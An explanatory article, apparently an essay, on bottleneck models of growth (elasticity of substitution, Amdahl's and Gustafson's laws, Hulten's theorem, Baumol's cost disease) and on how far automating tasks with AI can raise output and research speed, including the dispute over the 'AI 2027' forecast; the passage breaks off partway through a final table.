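# Bottleneck models of growth: what happens to output when one input is automated

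## What is a bottleneck, and how do economists measure one?

A bottleneck is a stage or input that a process needs and that limits the output of the whole process because it is hard to improve. Economists use bottleneck models of growth to work out how much total output rises when machines take over some stages and people keep the rest. The models are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), but they matter more now because forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1% a year to national output and the bank Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5%, according to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) gave a probability of at least 10% to AI driving growth of 30% a year at some point this century, and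 counted an unforeseen bottleneck among the strongest objections to that scenario.

A sandwich bar illustrates a bottleneck. One worker bakes bread, one makes cheese and one assembles the sandwiches. Each can do enough for six sandwiches an hour, so the bar sells six an hour. If machines take over the bread and cheese and work a thousand times faster, the bar has bread and cheese for 6,000 sandwiches an hour but still sells six, because one person assembles them all. If the baker and the cheesemaker move to assembly, output triples to 18 an hour. After that, a better oven adds nothing, and output rises only if assembly gets faster.

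Economists call the baker's move to the counter "reallocation." In this case, it turns no gain into a threefold one. The threefold limit is an instance of Amdahl's law from computer engineering.

### Complements and substitutes

In these models, production and research consist of tasks, which are steps that either a person or a machine can do. Two tasks are complements when doing more of one is worth little without more of the other, as with baking and assembling, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Davidson uses laptops and their users as a larger example of complements. A billion excellent new laptops would raise world output, and a second billion would raise it somewhat more, but after ten billion, another billion would add very little because there would be too few people to use them. If AI systems could do anything a person does with a laptop, that limit would go away.

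Machines can substitute for people and complement them at the same time. In Jones and Tonetti's model (2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*), a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within any one task, so firms use whichever is cheaper, but the outputs of different tasks are complements. A machine can therefore replace the baker entirely, while someone or something still has to assemble the bar. Similarly, in computing, machines invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

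A bottleneck is also called a weak link. The idea owes much to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly inspired the model. A rubber seal became brittle in the cold, and its failure destroyed the whole shuttle.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, offers a stricter definition. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the quantity of that work or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit. Restrepo's candidates include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that its quantity can stay fixed while everything else grows and the value of one more unit will still stay within a limit. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples. The definition concerns how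 much production needs the work, whoever performs it, and in Restrepo's model machines eventually do all of the bottleneck work.

A stage can also become a bottleneck without getting any worse. The assembler in the sandwich bar was no slower after the machines arrived. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, make the same argument about cars. Engine software and safety sensors improved quickly while batteries did not, which made batteries the constraint. Lithium-ion cells then largely removed that constraint, making possible mass-market electric cars and products few people had planned for, such as battery-powered drones. This history gives some reason for optimism about bottlenecks, since improving a slow component releases the gains it was holding back.

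### The elasticity of substitution

To get from pictures to numbers, economists need a measure of how easily tasks replace one another. The usual one is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It enters through a formula that combines the quantities of all the tasks, Yᵢ, into total output, Y:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The α's weight each task by its importance, and here they add up to 1. Economists call this a constant-elasticity (CES) function because σ stays the same however much of each task the economy has.

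Suppose two tasks each have a weight of one half and start at one unit, so output is also 1. The quantity of the first task then grows by some multiple while the second stays at one unit.

| σ | Exponent (σ−1)/σ | Output when task 1 rises 1,000-fold | Output when task 1 rises 1,000,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 266 | 250,500 | none |
| 1 (limit) | 0 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |
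| 1/2 | −1 | 1.998 | 1.999998 | 2 |
| near 0 (limit) | toward −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ = 2, a thousandfold improvement in one input raises output to (½ × √1,000 + ½ × 1)², or about 266. With σ = 1/2, it raises output to 1 ÷ (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1), or just under 2. Only σ differs between the two calculations, but output is more than a hundred times as high in the first.

Whether output has a ceiling depends on the sign of the exponent. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the term for task 1 grows with the quantity of task 1, and output keeps rising. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so almost all of the sum comes from the term for the scarce task. More of task 1 cannot push its own term below zero, so output can barely rise any further.

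Three of these cases are familiar averages. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. At σ = 1/2 it becomes the harmonic mean, which gives the average speed of a car that drives half the distance at one speed and half at another. Even if the car covers the fast half at infinite speed, it averages only twice its slow speed, because the slow half still takes just as long. As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smallest quantity, so the scarcest task alone determines it, as in the sandwich bar. When σ is infinite, the tasks are perfect substitutes and output is the ordinary arithmetic mean. Windows on Theory highlights the harmonic mean because, unlike the arithmetic and geometric means, it stays bounded when one quantity grows without limit.

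Jones and Tonetti also give a short version of the formula without weights. In that version, if every task but one is infinite, output equals the quantity of the remaining task. The ceiling and the starting point are both lower than in the table. With two tasks and σ = 1/2, output still doubles, from one half to 1.

The table holds the second task fixed. If workers start out evenly split between the two tasks, and those replaced by machines move to the second, output is still capped, but the cap is higher. At σ = 1/2, output can at most quadruple instead of double.

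The value of σ also depends on which inputs are being compared. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity between capital and labour, as broad categories, at no more than 1. Their central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks below 1, and point out that the elasticity between capital and labour differs from σ once firms can respond by automating more tasks. An economist can therefore believe that tasks are poor substitutes for one another and still expect machines to replace a great deal of labour.

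### What cost shares reveal

An input's cost share, s, is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. In competitive markets, 1% more of the input raises output by about s%. The effect of a large increase is harder to judge because the share changes as the input becomes plentiful.

Whether the plentiful task's share of spending rises or falls depends on σ. In the two-task example, each task starts with half of all spending. After the thousandfold increase, the plentiful task's share rises to about 97% at σ = 2, because buyers switch to it, and stays at half at σ = 1. At σ = 1/2, its share falls to about 0.1% because its price falls by far more than its quantity rises, and the scarce task takes the rest.

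If an input's share of spending falls after it becomes cheaper, that suggests it is a complement to the other inputs (σ below 1). Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Saint-Jacques (2022) apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects*. They assume that growth needs a scarce input that digital technology cannot copy. If ordinary labour and capital are complementary enough to that input, making either more abundant lowers that factor's price and share of income.

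The cost share is different from the automated share, which is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If a machine does task 1 in the example, the automated share is one half, but the cost share of the machine's work is a thousandth when σ = 1/2. Neither share measures how much the economy depends on the task, because at that σ output would fall to zero without task 1.

### Productivity, levels and growth

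Economists track these results with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. If output grows by 3% in a year and the combined inputs grow by 2%, TFP grows by roughly 1%.

Acemoglu and colleagues use TFP to look for bottlenecks directly. For each industry, they calculate the average TFP growth of its suppliers and how much that growth varies among them. Suppose two industries both have suppliers whose TFP grows by an average of 2% a year. In the first industry, TFP grows by 2% at every supplier. In the second, it grows by 4% at half the suppliers and not at all at the rest. If advances in different inputs are complements, the second industry should innovate less. Acemoglu and colleagues found this pattern across 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. Doubling the variance of suppliers' TFP growth was associated with about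 0.9 percentage points less TFP growth in the industry itself. Their list of leading bottlenecks includes pharmaceutical preparation, basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors.

A common shock might have hit suppliers and customers together. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this concern by using technological trends outside the United States to predict the unevenness. They find very similar results but still call the evidence suggestive. The evidence also concerns bottlenecks in innovation rather than production. In their model, firms combine inputs in the Cobb-Douglas way, with σ = 1, but inputs are complements in innovation because new products need several of them to have improved together. An economy could therefore have severe bottlenecks in innovation even if its bottlenecks in production are mild.

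A gain in TFP can have a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate, or a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the rate itself. Suppose two economies of equal size are growing by 2% a year. One gets a one-time gain of 20%, and the other's growth rate rises permanently to 3%. The first is ahead for 18 years, then falls further behind every year. In practice the two effects are hard to tell apart early on. If the 20% gain arrives gradually over a decade, growth runs at nearly 4% for those ten years and looks like a lasting rise in the rate.

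In at least one standard model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises the level of output but speeds up growth only temporarily. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, the longer Coefficient Giving study behind Davidson's summary, draws this result from the task model of Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In that model, growth stays higher only if more tasks keep being automated or if all of them are.

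### Where new ideas come from

Over long periods TFP rises mostly because people find better ways of doing things, so growth models need an account of research. The idea production function links the rate of technological progress to the effort that goes into research and to the knowledge that already exists. In a simple form:

growth rate of A = θ × S ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research effort, θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If β is positive, the same number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and S must grow β times as fast as A to keep the rate constant.

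The evidence favours a positive β. Coefficient Giving considers this evidence good and takes it to mean that steady TFP growth needs an exponentially growing number of researchers. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* models technological progress as a series of steps, each taking twice as many inventor-years as the one before. If everyone is an inventor and the population grows by 0.7% a year, the population doubles in a century and technology advances one step per century. If the population stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last.

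The formula also shows what a single boost to research would do. If machines double S once, while β equals 1 and the number of researchers keeps growing as before, technology at first grows twice as fast. But as A rises above its old path, ideas get harder to find sooner, and by the time technology is twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, growth has returned to its original rate. The boost therefore has a very large level effect but does not permanently raise growth.

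Whether machines can double S at all again depends on individual tasks, because research effort also has stages. Clancy compares them to a class project in which no student can leave until everyone has finished, so the slowest part sets the pace. The comparison holds only if every part is essential. Suppose machines can analyse data but only people can run experiments. The machines can effectively replace the experimenters if a laboratory can make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and much more analysis. Otherwise, the experiments limit the pace of discovery. Clancy's personal view is that a large subset of research tasks are bottlenecks of this kind.

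The same uncertainty applies to production. When machines make one essential input fast and almost free, what determines how much total output rises?

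## How much faster does a process run when one stage becomes instant?

When one stage of a process becomes instant, the process still takes as long as its other stages. Suppose one person runs the sandwich bar alone and divides the day equally among baking, cheesemaking and assembly. If a machine takes over the baking, each sandwich needs two thirds of the old working time, so output rises by half. If a machine makes the cheese too, output triples, as it did when the baker and the cheesemaker moved to assembly.

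Amdahl's law states this limit in general form. The computer designer Gene Amdahl used the argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) against machines built from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went to "housekeeping", or managing data rather than calculating with it. That share had barely changed in ten years, and the work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not divide it. Amdahl thought a machine built for a single purpose might cut housekeeping to a half of its original amount, but was unlikely to cut it to a third. These cuts would leave 20% or about 13% of the original work, so Amdahl put the limit at about five to seven times the original speed, even if everything else took no time.

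### The formula

Let a job take one unit of time, and let p be the fraction of that time that goes to a stage machines can speed up k times. The stage now takes p/k, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p).

| Share of time sped up (p) | Stage 10 times faster | Stage 100 times faster | Stage instant |
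|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When the machine does a third of the work (p = 1/3), making it ten times faster delivers most of the possible gain, and the next tenfold improvement adds almost nothing. With p at 0.95, there is more to gain from a faster machine, but the job can never run more than 20 times as fast. Once a machine is very fast, extending it to more of the work speeds up the job more than making the machine even faster. Going from 95% to 99% of the work raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times.

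Making one task much faster can speed up a whole project only slightly, because the other tasks still take as long as before. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives an example from chip design in which making 20% of the work 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, has reported speed-ups of up to 50 times for one selected workflow. If that workflow also took up 20% of a project, a 50-fold speed-up would make the project 1.24 times as fast.

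Amdahl's law extends to any number of stages, each with its own speed-up. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) shows that the overall speed-up is then the harmonic mean of the stages' speed-ups, weighted by each stage's share of the original time. This is the CES formula at σ = 1/2. In Amdahl's case, the mean is harmonic because each job needs every stage in full and the same computer or worker does the stages in turn, so time saved on one stage can be used for the others.

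### What the law assumes

The formula is plain arithmetic, so it holds for any job that meets its conditions. There are four of them:

- The work is fixed. People want the same job done as before, only sooner.
- The stages are fixed. The slow ones need as much work as they did before the fast one improved.
- The stages run in strict sequence, each starting when the last one ends.
- Nobody reallocates people or money to make the slow stages faster.

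*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists similar conditions for computers, including a fixed split between serial and parallel work, and argues that modern machines no longer meet them. Laboratories and offices often don't meet them either, though a failed condition can make the gain smaller as well as larger.

If two analysts study old data for four weeks and two experimenters then run tests for eight, the project takes twelve weeks. Making the analysis instant cuts this to eight weeks, a speed-up of 1.5. But if the analysts can also run tests, and the tests divide evenly among four people, the project takes four weeks and the speed-up is 3. Moving money within a research budget from the automated stage to the remaining ones has a similar effect, which a later section calculates.

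The speedup depends heavily on whether the slow work can be divided. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and machines or the tools for splitting up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of researchers and machines has usually been the tighter limit, but that could change if automation supplies far more researchers than anyone can coordinate.

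If the analysis and the tests in the same project run side by side, the project takes eight weeks because the tests do, and instant analysis saves no time. Adding up the weeks spent on each stage would put analysis at a third of the total and wrongly suggest a speed-up of 1.5. But if quick preliminary results let a team start building before the design is complete, the overlap shortens the project even though the slow stages take just as long.

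### When the job grows with the machine

In 1988 three researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Only 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial, meaning that the processors could not share it. Under Amdahl's law, those percentages limit the speed-up to about 110 to 200, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), newspapers and the journal *Science* ran articles suggesting that the Sandia team had disproved a basic law of computing.

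The team had dropped the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. Gustafson pointed out that people who get a more powerful computer usually use a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run about as long as before, rather than run the old problem faster. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while serial tasks such as loading the program hardly grow. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine and N is the number of processors, a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long for the same enlarged job. With s′ at 0.8% and N at 1,024, it would take about 1,016 times as long.

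The two formulas agree when each uses the serial share it was defined for. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* notes that Gustafson defines this share by the time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's formula needs the share on a single processor. The enlarged job would take so long on a single processor that the serial chores would make up less than 0.001% of the running time. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,016.

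Gustafson's measure counts the work a machine does, which may grow much faster than the value of the result. In a three-dimensional simulation, halving the distance between grid points takes eight times as many points and usually twice as many time steps, so 16 times the work. At that rate, a thousand times as much work makes the grid less than six times finer. The finer grid may be worth a lot to a weather forecaster but very little to someone whose old grid was already fine enough.

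How much AI speeds up a job depends on whether the human part stays small as the job grows. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026), a blog post about programming, predicts that software teams will keep adding AI agents until human coordination becomes the bottleneck. Liang (2026) reaches a stricter result with a mathematical model, which assumes that some fraction of the decisions in each task are new to the AI and need human judgement, and that the effort of specifying, checking and correcting the work grows with the size of the task. In this model, better agents reduce the human hours per task, but a task twice as large still takes twice as many human hours. Human effort stops growing with the job only when the fraction of new decisions reaches zero. Gustafson's argument therefore doesn't apply, because the slow part grows along with the fast part. This conclusion depends heavily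 on the assumption that larger tasks take more effort to check. If a fixed set of tests is enough to approve a program of any length, the human part need not grow.

### When a fast stage changes the slow ones

Amdahl's formula also assumes that the slow stages need as much work as before. To relax that, let r be the amount of slow work that remains, as a fraction of the old amount:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (r(1 − p) + p/k)

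The speed-up follows Amdahl's law when r, the fraction of the slow stage's work that remains, is 1. Suppose an engineering team spends a third of its time on simulation and two thirds on physical experiments. If simulation becomes instant, the whole process runs 1.5 times as fast. If the simulations are also good enough to replace half the experiments, r falls to one half and the process runs 3 times as fast.

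Some slow work may also be useful but not necessary. A programming team might spend half its time writing code and half discussing which design to build. If coding becomes ten times faster, Amdahl's law predicts a speed-up of 1.82. But the team held long discussions partly because building the wrong design wasted a lot of time. If it now builds several versions and discusses half as much, it works 3.3 times as fast. By contrast, if a safety regulator requires tests on a fixed number of patients, r stays at 1 for that stage, however good the simulations become. We can't tell from a stage's share of the time whether its work is necessary or only useful.

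The value of r can also rise above 1. Wang warns that AI agents can produce more chip designs than engineers and testing tools can check, so the number of candidates rises while the number of accepted changes falls. If writing the designs took 20% of the time and becomes instant, but the extra candidates make everything else take 30% longer, the project takes 4% longer than before.

### The dispute over "AI 2027"

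These objections came together in an argument about "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. It describes how AI systems could take over AI research and build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecast first estimates how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI tools or more computing power. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the median estimates as about 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more years to a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to superintelligence. The forecast then divides these times by the speed-ups its authors expect from AI at each milestone. If each speed-up stayed the same until the next milestone, the 117 years would shrink to less than two.

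Amdahl's law shows how little of the work could stay at its old speed, even if all the rest became instant:

| Milestone | Forecast speed-up of AI research | Most work that could stay at its old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% |

The essay objects that AI research involves far more than designing and running experiments. People also clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others. In the discussion below the essay, its author imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and research can become at most 100 times faster.

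The forecast addresses this objection in advance with an argument that amounts to lowering r. In its example, an AI is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 2. But if better choices mean that the laboratory needs only a fifth as many experiments, carrying them out takes a tenth of the original total time, and progress can be up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* accepts that this can happen with two activities but doubts that it works across a large and varied set. It also points out that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire later than the skill of carrying them out.

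Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed the essay author's mind with a reply that read each milestone as describing the AI's weakest relevant ability. On that reading, a "superhuman AI researcher" beats the best human researchers even at the task that would otherwise hold everything up, so no slow human stage is left. According to another reply, the forecast's AI researchers work 30 times faster than people, so even the ten bottleneck activities would go 30 times faster if AI were only as good at them as people are. This would raise the ceiling in the example from 100 to 3,000.

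*Updates from comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. However, defining the milestones more broadly makes them harder to reach. An AI that leaves no slow stage to humans must be good at nearly everything, and people would have to build it without its help. The objection is now about how long each milestone would take to reach, rather than how fast research would go afterward.

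Computing power is the other remaining limit, since faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Optimists argue that people differ greatly in how well they use the same computers. One participant guessed that the best employees at AI companies get about ten times as much out of their computing power as the median employee. An AI that was ahead of the best employees by two such tenfold gaps would get 100 times as much as they do. Another argument starts from an imagined company with OpenAI's computers but only 300 mediocre researchers, who think 100 times more slowly than normal. That company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, so having more, better and faster researchers should bring a large speed-up. Both arguments extrapolate from differences among people to far beyond the human range, where nobody in the exchange had measurements.

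Greenblatt's reply defeats the objection as the essay first put it, because the definition covers every human task and so leaves waiting for machines as the only bottleneck under Amdahl's law. But the reply doesn't make speed-ups of 250 or 2,000 times likely, since those also need enormous gains from a nearly fixed stock of computers. More recent evidence concerns much smaller speed-ups. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that AI has already helped to at least double the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. A later section examines this finding. By Amdahl's law, a doubling requires AI to speed up only half of the work, so both sides of the dispute could have expected it.

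### Why today's time shares can mislead

Using the law requires an estimate of p, which usually comes from asking people how they spend their time now. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 PhD students who do research on computer systems. Designing algorithms took 21.5% of their time and evaluating them took 20.1%. If AI made both instant and nothing else changed, research would go 1.7 times as fast. But the students formed their habits when testing was slow. If they could test a new algorithm in minutes, they would probably try many more and might spend less time choosing a promising one in advance.

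Errors in p change the ceiling most where AI can do most of the work. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics and about 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which gives speedup ceilings of 10 and 1.4. If each guess is off by five percentage points either way, the ceiling for aviation stays between 1.3 and 1.5, but the ceiling for mathematics could range from 6.7 to 20. Duraisamy adds that the proportions may change once AI crosses some threshold of ability.

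A stage's share of the total time also changes as soon as the stage speeds up. If a stage that took 95% of the time becomes 100 times faster, it takes only 16% of the new, shorter total. Further improvements to that stage could then add at most another 19% to the speed of the process, but the 16% share greatly understates how much the machines have already achieved.

A stage's share of time can differ greatly from its share of cost. For example, a research project might last ten months and cost $1 million, with computing taking one month and $600,000, and waiting for official approval taking five months and $20,000. If computing becomes instant and free, each project finishes only 1.11 times as fast, but the same budget pays for 2.5 times as many projects. If approval becomes instant and free instead, each project finishes twice as fast, but the budget pays for only 2% more projects.

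A patient waiting for one particular drug cares about a stage's share of the total time. A funder running hundreds of projects at once gets more results from savings on the expensive stage, even if no single project finishes much sooner. Amdahl's formula also works for costs if p is the stage's share of spending and k is the factor by which its price falls. It then gives how many times as many projects a fixed budget can buy, as long as each project still needs the same mix of work. An economy also runs many projects at once, so the cost share is usually the better starting point for estimating total output.

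## How much does national output rise when one input becomes almost free?

If an economy spends 3% of its income on electricity and power stations become 10% more productive, national output rises by about 0.3%, which is 10% of 3%. In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved that this rule holds for small improvements. Many forecasts of AI's effect on output start from this rule and differ mostly because economists put different numbers into it. The rule becomes inaccurate when an input becomes almost free, and the size of the error depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

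### Hulten's theorem

With gross domestic product (GDP) as the measure of national output, the rule for a small change is:

rise in output (%) ≈ (sales of the input ÷ GDP) × rise in its productivity (%)

A power industry that is 10% more productive can make the same electricity with roughly 10% less labour, fuel and equipment. The freed resources are worth about 0.3% of GDP, and the economy can use them to make other things of about that value. It hardly matters which things, because firms in competitive markets have already moved resources around until an extra dollar's worth of resources produces the same value everywhere.

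To apply the rule, an economist therefore needs to know total sales of electricity, including sales to other firms, but not who buys it or what they do with it. Suppose a mill sells $40 of flour to a bakery, and the bakery sells $100 of bread, the economy's only final product, so GDP is $100. If the mill becomes 1% more productive, it saves $0.40, or 0.4% of GDP. If the bakery becomes 1% more productive, the economy gets 1% more bread, because the bakery uses both its flour and its workers more productively. The two weights, 0.4 and 1, add up to 1.4. The weights of tasks, by contrast, are cost shares and add up to 1, because one task doesn't buy from another.

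Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that the rule holds for any technology with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, as long as the economy is efficient. The same fall in the cost of a task raises TFP by the same amount whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, although the split between wages and profits may be very different.

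### From the theorem to forecasts for AI

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. In a Fortune article, *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu writes that AI can meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade, and that firms that use it save a little over 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a TFP rise of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year. In the 2024 version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 0.66% is an upper limit.

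The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs in a 2024 reply. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel's own calculation gives 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate, or about 7% over ten years. To get 7% from Acemoglu's multiplication, AI would have to affect, say, a fifth of all tasks and save 35% on each. Hulten's theorem can't be used to determine which inputs are right. Acemoglu took his from studies of the tools available by 2024, and he doubted that AI would soon be reliable enough to help much in jobs such as medicine. Both numbers rise if the tools improve or more firms use them.

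The multiplication also leaves out some effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four channels that Acemoglu's paper distinguishes. The estimate counts two of them, AI taking over tasks and AI helping workers with the tasks they keep. It omits improvements in tasks that machines already do and the creation of new tasks.

Korinek and colleagues use the same rule with inputs that grow over time. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of the tasks that people do, and firms use it for 40% of that work, which cuts the cost of the work it does by about 36% (0.45 in logarithms). Labour receives 60% of national income, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. GDP rises by 8.3%, because firms also want more machines when machines take over tasks. The capital stock ends up about 14% larger than it would have been without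 AI, and since capital receives 40% of income, that adds about 5% to output. Forecasts of TFP and GDP can therefore differ widely even when the economists who made them agree about AI.

### Why the rule fails for large changes

Hulten's rule uses the input's current share of spending, but that share changes as the input gets cheaper. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi derived the correction in a 2019 paper that extends Hulten's theorem. A large gain is the sum of many small ones, each of which depends on the share at that point. If other inputs are complements to the cheaper one, its share shrinks, so later improvements add less than the first ones and the rule overestimates the gain. If they are substitutes, its share grows and the rule underestimates the gain.

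Software makes up about 2% of GDP. If σ is 1/2 and the economy gets twice as much software but the same amount of everything else, software's share falls to about 1%. Hulten's rule gives an output gain of 1.4% with the old share and 1.04% with the average of the old and new shares. The second estimate is close to the exact figure of 1.01%.

| Amount of software | Change in output, share fixed at 2% | Change in output, σ = 1/2 |
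|---|---|---|
| One tenth | −4.5% | −15% |
| Half | −1.4% | −2.0% |
| 10% more | +0.19% | +0.18% |
| Double | +1.4% | +1.0% |
| 10 times | +4.7% | +1.8% |
| 1,000,000 times | +32% | +2.0% |

The rule's estimate is nearly exact for a 10% improvement but about 16 times too high for a millionfold one. For losses, the estimate is too low. Losing nine tenths of its software would reduce this economy's output by 15%, while having ten times as much would raise output by less than 2%.

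Correcting for complementarity between tasks makes little difference for gains of the size that most forecasters expect by 2030. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it lowers the rise in TFP from 3.2% to 2.9%. Acemoglu's estimate is smaller still, so the correction matters even less there. His estimate is low mainly because he calculates that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks.

### Baumol's cost disease

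The economist William Baumol described the shrinking share in the 1960s, using the performing arts as a leading example. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far fewer hours of work for almost everything they make. Musicians would leave if their pay didn't keep up with factory pay, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

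It also slows growth. Suppose an economy spends half its income on goods and half on services, σ is 1/2, and workers move freely between the two. Productivity rises by 5% a year in goods and not at all in services. By Hulten's rule, output at first grows by 2.5% a year. After 94 years goods production is 100 times as productive, but goods account for only 9% of spending and growth has fallen below 0.5% a year. Productivity in goods is still rising by 5% a year, but about nine in ten workers now provide services, where it doesn't rise at all. Output has more than tripled by then, and it can never exceed four times its starting level.

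Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The early rise also fits their model, in which cheaper computing lowers the share but using computers for more tasks raises it. The second effect could have been larger in the late 1990s.

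### When an input becomes free

Jones and Tonetti ask what happens in the extreme case, when machines become infinitely productive at some fixed set of tasks. Call the share of spending on those tasks s, and write e for the exponent (σ − 1)/σ in the CES formula. The answer takes four steps:

1. Split the formula into a term for the tasks that become free and a term for all the others. The two terms add up to Y^e, where Y is output.
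2. In competitive markets, each term's fraction of that sum equals its share of spending. The term for the other tasks is therefore (1 − s) × Y^e.
3. The output of the free tasks goes to infinity. Because σ is below 1, e is negative, so their term goes to zero. The new output Y′ then satisfies Y′^e = (1 − s) × Y^e.
4. Divide both sides by Y^e and raise them to the power 1/e.

The result is:

Y′ ÷ Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

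When the cost share s is small, the proportional gain in output is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). The gain is about s at σ = 1/2 and about 3s at σ = 3/4. At σ = 1 the exponent becomes infinite, and so does output, however small the share.

For software, s is 2%, so making it infinitely productive raises GDP by 2% at σ = 1/2 and by 0.9% at σ = 0.3. The share is larger for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. Making all cognitive work free raises output by 50% at σ = 1/2 and by about 19% at σ = 0.3, their preferred value (they give 18%). At σ = 3/4, output would more than triple.

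Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from a later article by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP again rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, the same value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes for Jones and Tonetti's model. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore offsets raising the automated share from a third to a half. Economists have far better data on cost shares than on the elasticity between tasks, so I'd treat any single figure from the formula as an illustration.

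The formula also leaves out reallocation, so the people and machines that used to do the free tasks do nothing afterwards. This omission matters little for software, which uses about 2% of the economy's resources, but a lot for cognitive work, which uses a third. If these people and machines instead move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as those already doing them, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times its old resources. Output then rises by the same factor again, and the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ).

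| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 1/2, nobody moves | σ = 1/2, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
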